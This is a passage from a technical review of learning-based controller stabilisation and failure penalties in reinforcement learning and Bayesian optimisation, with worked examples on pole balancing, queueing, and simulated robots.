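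Werner and Peherstorfer build on a general version of this argument. They weight recorded steps so that the combined motion is stable, then apply the same weights to the recorded actions to get the controller. The steps can come from unstable trials. For example, weighting the first steps of the two failed pole trials by 0.54 and 0.46 gives a closed-loop factor of 0.54 × 1.1 - 0.46 × 1.3, or about 0, and a gain of 0.54 × 0.1 + 0.46 × 2.5, or about 1.2, which is well inside the stable range.

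Identifying the model takes at least N + p samples, while this construction can work with N. The saving is small for a cart and pole, which needs four samples instead of five. It is much larger when the motion involves only a few combinations of the measured variables, as it may in a simulated fluid with thousands of variables. Werner and Peherstorfer prove that if the motion has n independent dimensions and a stabilising controller exists, there are always n states from which a learner can construct one. With fewer than n states, no controller can stabilise every system that fits the data.

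They demonstrated the method by stabilising a simulated flow behind a cylinder with less data than fitting a model would require. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable set of n states exists, so the first n states a learner meets may not form one. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) addresses which data to collect.

### Limits on learning to stabilise

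Even a learner that uses every measurement perfectly cannot always avoid a large failure. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) study a learner that must control an unknown system in one continuous run, without resets, a simulator or a stabilising controller to start from. They prove that for every learning method there is a system on which the method's cost is exponential in the number of state variables.

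Chen and Hazan's hard example is the noiseless system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a large matrix of random numbers and the learner has one action for every state variable. If the learner knew A, it could choose u(t) = −Ax(t) and bring the state to zero in one step. But at each step the learner finds out the effect of A on at most two new directions, those of the current state and action. In the remaining directions the next state is random as far as the learner can tell, so no choice of action can cancel it. Chen and Hazan scale A so that, with high probability, the squared size of this unpredictable part at least doubles at every step. With 800 state variables, the squared size of the state exceeds 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, after 100 steps.

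A larger failure penalty would not help here, because the learner lacks the information it needs to avoid the growth. Resets would provide that information. If each trial could start with an error of 1 in a single chosen variable, 800 one-step trials would reveal the whole matrix A, and no state would grow for more than one step.

Chen and Hazan also give a method whose cost is close to this limit. It applies exponentially growing pulses, so that the response to each one is much larger than the lingering effects of everything before it. It estimates A and B from the responses, then computes a stabilising controller and uses it to bring the state back down. They leave open whether a learner could achieve the same result with smaller actions.

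The exponential growth is milder if few directions are unstable. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) presents a learner that, like the one from Toso and colleagues, stabilises only the unstable part of the system. This learner gets below the general lower bound when the unstable part has fewer dimensions than the whole state.

Other systems are hard because they reveal too little, even though their states do not explode. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, consider systems whose uncontrolled spectral radius is at most 1, and limit the average energy of the actions. They give a simple example with two state variables:

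x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + α x₂(t) + w₁(t), x₂(t+1) = u(t) + w₂(t)

The action affects x₁ only through x₂. If the controller responds to x₁ alone, with u = -k x₁, the closed loop is stable only when αk is between 0 and 1. The learner therefore has to know the sign of α, since a gain with the wrong sign pushes x₁ away from its target. If the noise and the actions all have variance 1, distinguishing α from zero by two standard errors takes about 200 steps when α = 0.1 and 20,000 when α = 0.01.

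A chain of such links makes the problem much worse. Suppose that the action reaches the last state variable through a series of others, each passing on half of what it receives, and that noise affects only the last variable. Learning the sign of the last link then takes about 64 steps with three variables and about 4 million with eleven. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables in systems with fewer actions than state variables. They also show that, if every link has at least a certain strength, this number grows at most exponentially with the number of steps the actions need to influence every variable. A system with many variables is therefore still easy to learn if its actions reach all of them quickly.

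Some of these systems are hard to stabilise because the model is hard to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) presents others in which noise excites every pattern of motion, so A and B are easy to estimate, yet the number of samples needed for stabilisation still grows exponentially. For these systems, an estimate that looks accurate by ordinary standards can still lead to a destabilising controller.

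### Learning only the failures that matter

A learner does not have to discover every action that leads to failure. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start with a nominal controller, which performs the task but is not always safe. If the controller's action is not permitted, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The filter gives the right result if it permits the nearest safe action and excludes all unsafe actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as that safe one. They call these unsafe actions the critical set.

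The weak motor can change the pole's lean by at most 1° per step and can save the pole only from leans of up to 5°. At a lean of 4.8°, the next lean is 5.76° plus the action, so the action must be -0.76 or lower. A nominal controller with a gain of 0.1 chooses -0.48, which is unsafe, and the nearest safe action is 0.28 away. The critical set at this lean therefore runs from just above -0.76 to -0.20. Actions between -0.20 and 1 also push the lean past 5°, but a filter that wrongly permits them causes no harm, because -0.76 is closer to the nominal action.

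Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovercraft whose only state variable was its height and whose only action was its thrust. The learner started with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe at each height, and followed the nominal controller wherever the estimate allowed. After 20 episodes of up to 10 steps each, it had collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last in episode 15. Its estimate of the set of safe state-action pairs was 43% too small, yet the filtered controller differed from the best safe one by only 2% of the thrust range on average, and by 10% at most.

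In a second test, the nominal controller chose its thrust at random, so every unsafe action was critical. The learner explored much more widely, and after 197 samples its estimate was only 9% too small. So the saving in the first test depended on having a definite nominal controller. The critical set changes whenever the controller changes. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much data a learner needs if it improves its controller at the same time.

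These learners attach each failure to the state and action that caused it, rather than giving the failed controller a score of infinity, and a statistical model extends the result to similar cases. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, developed the learning method used in the hovercraft tests. They note that failures "often provide little gradient information", and replace the yes-or-no signal with a measure of how many safe actions remain in each state.

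For the pole with the weak motor, the possible actions form a range 2 wide. All of them are safe at a lean of 3°, but the safe range narrows to 1.2 at 4° and 0.24 at 4.8°. At 5°, the only safe action is a full push back. The measure therefore falls before the pole can no longer be saved, whereas a penalty at 12° arrives many steps later. The learner estimates the measure from the next state and a signal of whether the machine has failed. Each step passes information back from a state to the action that led to it, so over repeated trials the learner gradually discovers the danger of earlier actions.

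### When caution stops learning

Avoiding failure and learning about the machine can require different actions. Control engineers call this problem dual control, a term Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960. An action has to both correct the present error and produce data that improves later actions.

A controller that considers only the next error can become too cautious. Suppose a is known but b is not, and the learner's estimate of b has mean m and variance P. The expected squared error at the next step, apart from the noise, is

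(a x + m u)² + P u²

The last term penalises large actions because their effect is uncertain. The best action is u = -kx with k = am/(m² + P). For the pole, with a = 1.2 and m = 1, the gain k is 1.2 when the learner is certain, 0.6 when P = 1 and 0.12 when P = 9. If the true b is 1, a gain of 0.12 is too small to stabilise the pole.

The learner also finds out little about b from a small action. At a lean of 1°, a gain of 0.12 produces an action of -0.12, and with noise of variance 1 this lowers P only from 9 to about 8. If b drifts enough to add more than 1 to P at each step, the uncertainty increases and the next gain is even smaller. Eventually the controller almost stops acting, which control engineers call the turn-off effect. This can last a long time in a stable system, but in an unstable one the error grows until even a small gain produces a large action. The learner then obtains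 useful data, but the machine may already be close to failure.

An infinite penalty can have the same effect on a learner that takes its uncertainty into account. Every untried action that might cause failure then has an infinite expected penalty, so the learner keeps to actions it already knows to be safe, if it knows of any, and never finds out whether others are safe too.

However, Heim and colleagues cite earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel, who found that cautious exploration can often converge faster. This is plausible when the machine cannot recover from failure, since a learner that survives can keep collecting data. The turn-off effect arises when caution suppresses actions that would have been informative.

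In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues call the general problem safe exploration. To learn about its surroundings, a learning system must sometimes take actions that do not look best on current information, but in the physical world some of these actions may destroy or trap it. Designers can often program a specific response to a known danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when a system can fail in too many ways for designers to list.

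Only one of the reviewed approaches changes the objective, by giving rare disasters more weight. The others change how or where the system explores. It can learn from demonstrations, practise in a simulator, stay within a region known to be safe, ask a person before risky actions, or take only actions from which a trusted controller could recover.

A trusted controller could also let the learner collect data from unstable trials without running them to failure, by taking over whenever the state reached a set limit. For the system with a = 1.5, ten trials that each end at x = 12 together determine a to within about 0.03, roughly as well as a single trial that runs to x = 38. But this requires a controller that can already stabilise the machine from that limit. An engineer without one must rely on resets or a simulator, or accept the growth that Chen and Hazan showed to be unavoidable in a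 single run.

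## Simulations that measure what failure penalties do

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a learning run a hundred times, change only the penalty or the information the learner receives, and count the failures. Their experiments show that the size of the penalty matters, but a learner can still fail under a severe penalty if it cannot identify which actions led to the failure.

### Infinity as the experimenters' score

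Tu and Recht compared learning methods on Recht's problem of cooling three heat sources, the full version of the one-gain cooling example. They recorded 20-step rollouts in which every action was random noise, then gave the same recordings to several methods, each of which computed a controller. They calculated each controller's cost on the true system over unlimited time, scoring unstable controllers as infinite. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

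One method, which was model-based, estimated A and B by least squares and computed the best controller as if the estimates were exact. Another, least-squares policy iteration, used no model. It starts with a controller and estimates from the data the total future cost that follows each combination of state and action. It then switches to the controller that picks the action with the lowest estimated total in every state, and repeats.

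Policy iteration needs a first controller with a finite cost. In one comparison, Tu and Recht used a discount factor of 0.98, but applying no control would still have given an infinite cost, because √0.98 times the uncontrolled spectral radius is about 1.014, which is above 1. They therefore supplied a controller that reduced every error to 60% of its size at each step. This controller was safe, but its discounted cost was 7.6 times the lowest possible, and its average cost was 5.8 times the lowest possible.

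Policy iteration received the infinite score if it produced an unstable controller at any stage, and the model-based method received it if its one controller was unstable. The score could not affect the learning, because all the data was recorded before either method computed anything.

If an unstable controller gets an infinite score, a single failure makes the mean infinite. Suppose 95 runs end 10% above the optimal cost and 5 end with an unstable controller. The mean excess is infinite, while the median is 10%. Replacing infinity with a large number makes the mean finite, but the result depends on the number chosen. A score of 1,000 for each failure gives a mean of about 50, and a score of a million gives about 50,000. The median is 10% in every case, and it stays finite as long as fewer than half the runs fail. However, a method that fails in 40 runs out of 100 may have nearly the same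 median as one that never fails. Tu and Recht therefore reported medians and quartiles of the cost, and separately counted how often each method produced a stable controller.

In the discounted comparison, policy iteration with 3,000 steps of data produced stable controllers less often than the model-based method did with 250, and its median excess cost was similar. This comparison used a looser definition of "stable", which required only a finite discounted cost. It allowed a spectral radius of up to about 1.010, so errors could grow by about 1% per step. For the average cost, policy iteration needed more than ten times as much data as the model-based method to come within 10% of the optimum.

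Tu and Recht's theory may explain the gap. Their upper bound on the data needed to estimate the future cost of a single controller grows with the square of the number of state variables. An earlier bound for the whole model-based design grows only in proportion to that number. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that policy iteration must be worse.

They also tested a cautious model-based method, which looks for one controller that stabilises every system within a given distance of the estimated one. If it finds one and the distance is large enough to include the true system, the controller is certain to stabilise that system. The method performed about as well as the ordinary model-based one when the distance was set to the exact estimation error, and slightly worse when it was set to twice that error. A designer who can bound the error in the model can therefore rule out instability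 before the first trial, without choosing a failure penalty.

Policy iteration might have been at a disadvantage because it needed a stabilising controller to start from. Krauth, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, avoided this problem by using a system that is stable without control, with 0.95 on the diagonal of A instead of 1.01, so every method could start from zero gain. They compared the model-based method with policy iteration, policy gradients and random search, using up to a million steps of data and 100 trials. The model-based method still needed the least data. Random search did best among the others, with policy iteration close behind. The instability of the cooling system therefore cannot be the only reason policy iteration needed more data in 2017.

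### Reckless and timid learners

In other simulations, the learner does receive the penalty. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) warn that a low collision penalty can make a robot reckless and a high one can discourage it from exploring. They did not vary the penalty to test this, but the rewards in their simulated maze show how it could happen.

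A small disc has to reach a target without touching the outer boundary or a hole in the floor. Reaching the target adds 10 to the score and a collision subtracts 10, and either one ends the trial. Each step subtracts 0.01 plus 0.01 times the distance to the target. A trial lasts at most 100 steps, so a disc that stays one unit away from the target for the whole trial scores -2. The table compares this score with those for attempts to reach the target, ignoring the small step penalties on the way.

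| Collision penalty | Average score if 30% of attempts crash | Highest crash risk at which trying beats standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | any |
| 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 100 | -23 | 11% |

With a penalty of 1, even driving straight into the hole scores better than waiting. With a penalty of 100, a beginner that crashes in three out of ten attempts scores better by standing still, so it never improves enough to make trying worthwhile. A skilled controller that crashes once in a hundred attempts would average about 9 at the same penalty. The high penalty may therefore prevent a learner from acquiring the skill, although it is harmless once the learner has it.

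Pham and colleagues kept the penalty at 10 and restricted the actions instead. A person steered the disc through the maze 500 times, producing 7,228 examples of safe actions. The team generated 15,994 examples of bad actions, partly by finding moves that would cause an immediate collision and partly by reversing the person's moves. A neural network learned from these examples to set two linear limits on the action at each position. During reinforcement learning, the limits served as a safety filter, like the one in the hovercraft tests. The learner started with higher rewards than one without the limits, because it avoided most early collisions, and it also finished with higher rewards.

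A collision is harder to attribute to one action when the disc has momentum, because the disc may already be moving too fast to stop. Pham and colleagues therefore trained a second controller solely to keep the disc safe. If it could do so for a set number of steps after an action, the program labelled that action safe. If it failed in repeated attempts, the program labelled that action and the ones after it unsafe. The labels approximate the viability kernel, but their accuracy depends on how good the recovery controller is. With randomly placed obstacles, the main controller could learn from the positions of the disc and the target, while the constraint network handled the obstacles.

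### Varying the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size. Their learner crossed a grid to a goal while avoiding a lava square near the start. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen action a quarter of the time. They tried lava penalties from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 trials each.

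Controllers trained with small penalties often ended in the lava, while large penalties made controllers safer but lengthened training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues plotted the results on normalised scales, so the plots show the direction of the trade-off more clearly than its size. The negative reward for each step partly explains why a small penalty is dangerous. If the goal were 15 steps away, the controller would lose 1.5 on the way and gain 1 on arrival, for a total of −0.5. With no lava penalty, it would score higher by dying quickly.

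To set the penalty without trial and error, they derived the formula

p = (R_max - R_min) D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected duration of a trial, over all starting states and all controllers that eventually finish. C measures how much the choice of controller matters. For two controllers, take the starting state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest such difference between any two controllers.

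In the simplest example, each step gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two. The penalty replaces the ordinary reward when the agent enters the unsafe state, so it must exceed 2 to make the goal the better choice. With a reward range of 1, D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives the same answer. If randomness reduced C to 0.2 and left D unchanged, the required penalty would rise to 10. The formula is consistent with the earlier theory, in which the required penalty is larger when failure takes longer to occur and when the controllers' risks are more similar.

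The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe optimal controllers, but in their own calculations for the example, a penalty without the factor D was already enough when the outcome of each action was almost random.

D and C are hard to measure, so the learner uses a simpler estimate. It records the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty for each failure. If its values have ranged from -2 to 0.9, the next failure carries a penalty of 2.9. That failure lowers the values of states near the lava, perhaps as far as -2.9, in which case the penalty for a later failure would be 3.8. The penalty can rise after repeated failures but never falls, so a long run of bad luck could leave it much larger than necessary.

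On the grid, this estimate gave a good balance between failures and learning time. The learner ended with a small penalty when its actions always worked as intended, and with larger ones when random actions replaced a quarter or half of its choices. The larger penalties led it to take longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often as randomness increased, because the lava was next to the start.

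### Fixed penalties and limits on failure

A designer can also set a limit on failures and let the learning program determine the penalty. Two common methods are constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the limit, and the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while failures exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared both with unconstrained learning in 2019, when they introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the unconstrained method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), accumulated much more cost from hazards than the constrained ones. Plain TRPO did not account for the hazards, so the comparison shows the benefit of limiting failures but not how a limit compares with a well-chosen penalty.

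Nangue Tasse and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by changing one of the tasks. A simple robot drives to a series of goals, and in their version touching a hazard ends the trial with a reward of -1. They compared four learners over ten runs each:

| Learner | Treatment of a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | fixed reward of -1 | high return, many failures |
| TRPO with Lagrangian method | failure limit of 0, adjustable penalty | similar to TRPO |
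| CPO | failure limit of 0 | similar to TRPO |
| TRPO with estimated penalty | penalty from the range of values | far fewer failures, lower return |

The first three learned to collect reward quickly over short trips that were likely to end in a collision. A limit of zero did not prevent this, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of raising reward while reducing cost. The result suggests that a fixed penalty of 1 was too small for this task. The experiment did not include a larger fixed penalty, so it does not show that fixed penalties are worse than estimated ones.

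The advantage also depended on ending the trial at failure. In the original task, the robot can drive through a hazard and continue, so the learner with the estimated penalty received that penalty at every step inside a hazard. It still had the fewest violations but had trouble reaching the goals. The formula assumes that failure ends the trial, so it offers no guarantee in this version.

### How early failures can stop exploration

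*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) separates the penalty from the information that accompanies it, in experiments on learners that become too cautious after early failures. It relates this caution to primacy bias, the tendency of a neural network to remain strongly influenced by its earliest data.

Mani and colleagues' first example is a grid representing an island. The learner sees an image of the whole grid and has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which brings a heavy penalty and ends the trial. Each trial uses one of four maps, so the learner cannot memorise a single route. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every action in every state. The DQN learned to avoid the water but seldom reached the goal. Early falls into the water lowered its estimates everywhere, including in squares far from the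 shore. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the trial ended at 100 steps.

They then added one number to the input, the distance to the nearest water. With the same penalty, the network gave low values to squares beside the water and higher values to squares further away. It explored more of the island and converged to an optimal controller. The first network had failed because it had not learned from the image which squares the penalty should apply to, not because the penalty in itself was too large for learning.

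Restarting the network, a known remedy for primacy bias, caused significantly more failures and did not significantly improve performance.

Mani and colleagues also varied how strictly a learner had to avoid failure. A simulated hand with 24 joints had to turn a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen counted as failure. They trained CPO with several limits on drops. A trial can contain at most one drop, so a limit of 0.1 allows drops in about 10% of trials. They regarded a lower limit as essentially the same as a heavier penalty. Lowering the limit made both drops and successful movements rarer. At a limit of 0.01, the hand learned nothing about the task and ended up not moving.

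This agrees with the maze calculation, in which an unskilled learner under a heavy penalty does best by standing still. But a limit and a penalty differ in some respects, so a designer cannot determine from this experiment which fixed penalty would have stopped the hand from moving.

A designer usually cannot supply a number like the distance to the water, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate one from experience. After each trial, the program labels every state with the number of steps left before failure, or a maximum value if no failure occurred. The network learns the probability of each number of steps, and the controller receives these probabilities along with the ordinary measurements. The controller can therefore distinguish a state from which past trials usually failed within four steps from one where failure was rare or distant.

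They added this network to four constrained learning methods and ran each version five times. The table gives the results for the pen.

| Method | Return without / with the extra network | Drops in training without / with the extra network |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 / 7,176 | 6,667 / 4,797 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 / 5,963 | 6,629 / 5,311 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 / 4,094 | 9,100 / 6,316 |
| CRPO | 7,893 / 8,800 | 5,752 / 4,626 |

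Every method dropped the pen less often and achieved higher returns. The gain in return is clearest for CPO, at 73%. For the other three methods, it is smaller than the variation between runs. In a driving simulation, the same addition raised CPO's success rate from about 9% to 47% and lowered its total collision cost from 2,715 to 1,997.

SauteRL, which had the most drops, already gives the controller one kind of safety information, its remaining failure budget. Mani and colleagues suggest that this did not help because the budget stays the same until the pen falls. Giving CPO a single estimate of the chance of failure under its current controller also brought no improvement. The distribution of steps to failure worked best when the network learned it from many past controllers instead of only the current one.

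The extra network can miss unavoidable failures near the edge of the viability kernel. For example, at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a crash, failure is already certain but many steps away, so the state looks safe. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider such cases unusual for robots.

### Forgetting failures

A learner may also start failing again after it has learned to avoid failure. Many programs train their networks on a store of recent experience. As the controller improves, failures become rare, and newer data gradually replace the records of earlier failures. The network's value estimates for dangerous states can then drift upwards, because nothing in the data corrects them, until the controller enters those states and fails again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues called this cycle the Sisyphean curse in 2016.

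A larger penalty does not solve the problem by itself, because the network can lose its estimate of a large penalty as well as a small one. Lipton and colleagues proposed "intrinsic fear" as a remedy. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues summarise it, a separate network learns the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The program multiplies this probability by a constant, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the value the main network is learning to predict. With a fear factor of 10, an estimated 30% chance of failure lowers that value by 3 before any failure occurs.

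The main network therefore still receives a warning signal even when its recent data contain no failures. However, this signal can discourage useful actions near danger, so the controller may no longer be optimal for the original reward. The designer also has to choose the fear factor, which is much the same problem as choosing a penalty.

### An infinite average cost that did not prevent drift

Some systems have no natural point at which to end a trial and apply a penalty. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) studies one such system, a server that handles two queues of jobs. At each step the server chooses one queue, and the reward is minus the number of jobs waiting. Serving an empty queue while jobs wait in the other wastes the step. A controller that does this too often lets the queues grow without limit.

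The long-run average cost of such a controller is infinite, as it is for a destabilising controller in LQR, so the objective already penalises instability as severely as possible. Yet proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning method, ended with growing queues in every experiment where it was trained to minimise this cost directly. In the simplest version, about 40% of its actions were still destabilising after training.

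The learner receives only the finite cost of each step, and one wasted step changes that cost very little. Random arrivals and failed service attempts obscure the difference further. A queue can grow after a sensible action because a new job arrives at the same moment, and it can stay the same after a wasted step. Pavse and colleagues examined the learner's estimates before its first update and found that destabilising actions appeared worse than average by only 0.09 standard deviations. Once the queues had grown, the network also had to evaluate lengths far beyond those it had trained on, such as 10,000 jobs after training on queues of about 10.

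Their remedy adds a charge for growth and a credit for shrinkage. The cost of a step becomes

c(t) + L(x(t+1)) - L(x(t))

where c(t) is the ordinary cost and L is a measure of how far the system is from its target, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths. Suppose that one queue has 10 jobs and the other is empty. If a job arrives, the ordinary cost is 11 and the extra charge is 121 - 100 = 21. If the server completes a job instead, the ordinary cost is 9 and the extra term is 81 - 100 = -19. The difference between the two outcomes grows from 2 to 42.

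The additional terms cancel over time. Their average over T steps is

(L(x(T+1)) - L(x(1))) / T

which tends to zero if the expected value of L stays bounded. Under this condition, Pavse and colleagues prove that the new cost has the same optimal controllers as the old one. It gives the learner an earlier signal of instability without changing what counts as the best controller.

With the squared measure, destabilising actions appeared 0.25 standard deviations worse than average instead of 0.09, and the learner soon stopped taking them. After 100,000 steps, the total number of waiting jobs was at most 20 with probability 0.95. For the learner without the penalty, the total was never that low.

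The size of the penalty also affected the results. Pavse and colleagues replaced the squares with powers from 1 to 5 and tested them on six queueing systems, with 20 runs each. Moderate powers generally worked best under heavy load, and a power of 3 did reasonably well in all six systems. A power of 1 penalised growth too weakly in some systems, while high powers made the penalties vary so much that learning suffered. At a power of 5, adding one job to a queue of 100 increases the penalty for that step by about 510 million. In one system with a very high load, every method they tried was unstable.

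They also compressed the queue lengths, for example by taking logarithms, before giving them to the network. Compression alone did not stabilise the queues, and in a difficult system, the penalty for growth alone performed much worse than the two together. In four of the six systems, the full method matched or beat MaxWeight, a standard queueing rule that uses prior knowledge of part of the system's dynamics.

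### Free resets and harmless failures

All these results come from simulations, in which a failure damages nothing. In the pen task, even the safest of the eight versions dropped the pen more than 4,600 times per training run. If a person needed one minute to replace the pen after each drop, this would take about 77 hours for the safest version and about 111 hours for CPO without the extra network, not counting any damage to the robot hand.

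The best penalty can also depend on how hard it is to reset the system after a failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared penalties in their grid experiment by the final controller's failure rate and the number of steps needed to train it. A penalty could score well on both measures and still cause many failures during training. Those failures matter little in a simulator, but on a real machine an engineer might accept slower learning to avoid a few crashes. The simulated tasks also treat all failures of one kind as equal, whereas a real robot may need no repair after touching an obstacle slowly but may be destroyed if it hits the obstacle at full speed.

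Some of the methods rely on the simulator. To decide whether an action was safe, Pham and colleagues repeatedly reset the disc to the state that followed the action and ran the recovery controller from there. On a real vehicle, that would mean recreating the same position and speed just before a possible collision. If the state can't be restored directly, they suggest replaying the recorded actions, but this requires fine control over the conditions and exposes the machine to the same danger each time.

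Pavse and colleagues used no resets, so their learner had to recover from its own mistakes. But a simulated queue can grow to any length without causing harm, and the learner can keep collecting data from it.

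## Experiments on real machines: tuning controllers when some trials crash

A learner on a real robot cannot run the thousands of trials that a simulator allows. Engineers therefore often use Bayesian optimisation, which can tune a few controller parameters in several dozen trials. This method is unusually sensitive to the failure penalty because it fits one statistical model to the costs of all past trials, including crashes. A badly chosen penalty can distort the predicted costs of controllers that work.

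### How Bayesian optimisation works

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the cost as an unknown smooth function of the controller's parameters. For any controller it gives a predicted cost and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar controllers have similar costs. With one gain, a common choice for the correlation between the costs of gains k and k′ is

exp( -(k - k′)² / (2ℓ²) )

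where the length scale ℓ determines how far the result of one trial carries. With ℓ = 0.5, gains that differ by 0.4 have a correlation of 0.73, and gains that differ by 1.1 have a correlation of only 0.09.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Run a controller and record its cost.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the costs so far.
3. Score every untried controller with an acquisition function. One common choice, expected improvement, is the average amount by which the cost might fall below the best so far. A controller can score well because its predicted cost is low or because the prediction is very uncertain.
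4. Choose the controller with the highest score for the next trial.

Bayesian optimization needs only a measured cost, not a model of the machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 hardware studies and traces the method's first use on hardware in control and robotics to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait.

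### What one crash does to the model

Take the pole with a = 1.2, b = 1 and both cost weights equal to 1. Its cost is 2.13 at a gain of 0.6, 1.95 at 0.8 (close to the best) and 2.44 at 1.2. Suppose the learner has tried 1.2, which worked, and 0.1, which let the pole fall. If it records the fall as a cost of p, a Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.5 and a prior mean of zero predicts the cost at 0.8 as

0.70 × 2.44 + 0.31 × p

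After a third trial, at a gain of 0.6, the prediction becomes

0.89 × 2.13 + 0.31 × 2.44 - 0.19 × p

| Cost recorded for the crash | Predicted cost at 0.8 after two trials | After three trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 33 | -16 |
| 1,000 | 315 | -188 |

With a large penalty, the model predicts a very high cost for an excellent controller after two trials. After a third trial, it predicts an impossible negative cost for the same controller, because a smooth curve that drops steeply from 1,000 at 0.1 to 2.13 at 0.6 continues below zero. With an infinite penalty, the prediction would be plus infinity after two trials and minus infinity after three. The LQR cost of the failed controller is infinite, but the model cannot use that value.

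In practice, the program also re-estimates the length scale after each trial. Stenger and Abel (2022) show in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* that a jump in cost at the edge of the stable range leads the program to choose a short length scale, which makes the model worse everywhere. If ℓ fell to 0.1 in the example, the correlation between the costs at 0.8 and 1.2 would be 0.0003, so the successful trial at 1.2 would provide almost no information about the cost at 0.8.

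### A robot that balances a pole, with a fixed penalty

In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) used fixed penalties on Apollo, a humanoid robot that balanced a pole by moving one hand. The learner varied the weights in an LQR design, and for each choice of weights the program computed the best gains for an approximate linear model of the pole. This excluded controllers that would destabilise the model, but some of the remaining ones still destabilised the real pole.

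Each trial lasted two minutes. If the hand moved too far or accelerated too hard, the team stopped the trial and recorded a cost of 3.0 in searches over two weights, or 5.0 in the search over four weights. They aimed to set this cost slightly above that of a poor but stable controller. Their acquisition function, Entropy Search, selected the trial expected to give the most information about the location of the minimum, even if that trial was likely to fail. This suited the experiment because failures did no damage.

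| Pole and search | Trials until the final choice | Cost of first controller | Cost of final controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pole, two weights | 20 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Long pole, two weights | 20 | failed | 0.059 |
| Long pole, four weights | 46 | failed | 0.040 |

The final costs are averages over five further runs. The first search also began with five preliminary trials. The long pole was twice the length of the short one, but the LQR design used the model of the short pole, so the first controller failed. The learner still found controllers that worked well. Marco and colleagues do not say in their text how many trials failed, but their plot for the four-weight search shows failures throughout.

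The same penalty had very different effects in the two settings. Its value, 3.0, was less than three times the cost of the first controller on the short pole, but about 50 times the cost of the final two-weight controller on the long one. When the team moved to four weights, they had to restart the search twice to adjust the penalty and the Gaussian process settings.

### Why the penalty is hard to choose in advance

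*Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* describes a search that went wrong because a controller that kept the pole up, though badly, had a higher cost than the penalty for letting it fall. Marco and colleagues raised the penalty and started again, discarding the earlier data because the old penalty had influenced which controllers the search tried.

They give three reasons why measurements from a failed trial do not solve the problem. First, the costs may be orders of magnitude larger than those of stable controllers. Second, if the operator stops the trial early to prevent this, the recording is too short to compare with a full trial and can even make an unstable controller look better than a good one, as in the 20-step cooling trials. Third, the sensor data may be difficult or impossible to retrieve after an emergency stop.

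A designer who sets the penalty before the first trial therefore has to guess the cost of the worst stable controller and avoid a penalty so far above that cost that it distorts the model.

### A crash as a cost above an unknown threshold

Marco and colleagues' alternative is to record only what the designer knows about the cost of an unstable controller, which is "Nothing, except that it should be a somewhat large number." The model contains a threshold c that separates the costs of successful trials from those of crashes, and the learner estimates c from the data. If f is the unknown true cost of a controller, the likelihood of one trial is

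success with measured cost y: H(c - f) × N(y; f, σ²)

crash: H(f - c)

where H is 1 if its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and N is the normal density of y with mean f and noise variance σ². A success is ordinary evidence about the cost, with the added condition that f is at most c. A crash rules out every cost below c and treats all higher costs as equally compatible with the result.

In the pole example, suppose the Gaussian process has a prior standard deviation of 1. Before the crash, the trials at 0.6 and 1.2 give a predicted cost of 0.91 at a gain of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Suppose the threshold c is 2.44, the highest cost of any successful trial. Conditioning on the cost at 0.1 being above c raises the prediction there to about 2.7. The predicted cost at 0.8 is then 2.13, close to the true 1.95. If a later controller works but has a cost of 10, the threshold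 rises, the predicted costs of crashed controllers rise with it, and the search can continue without a restart.

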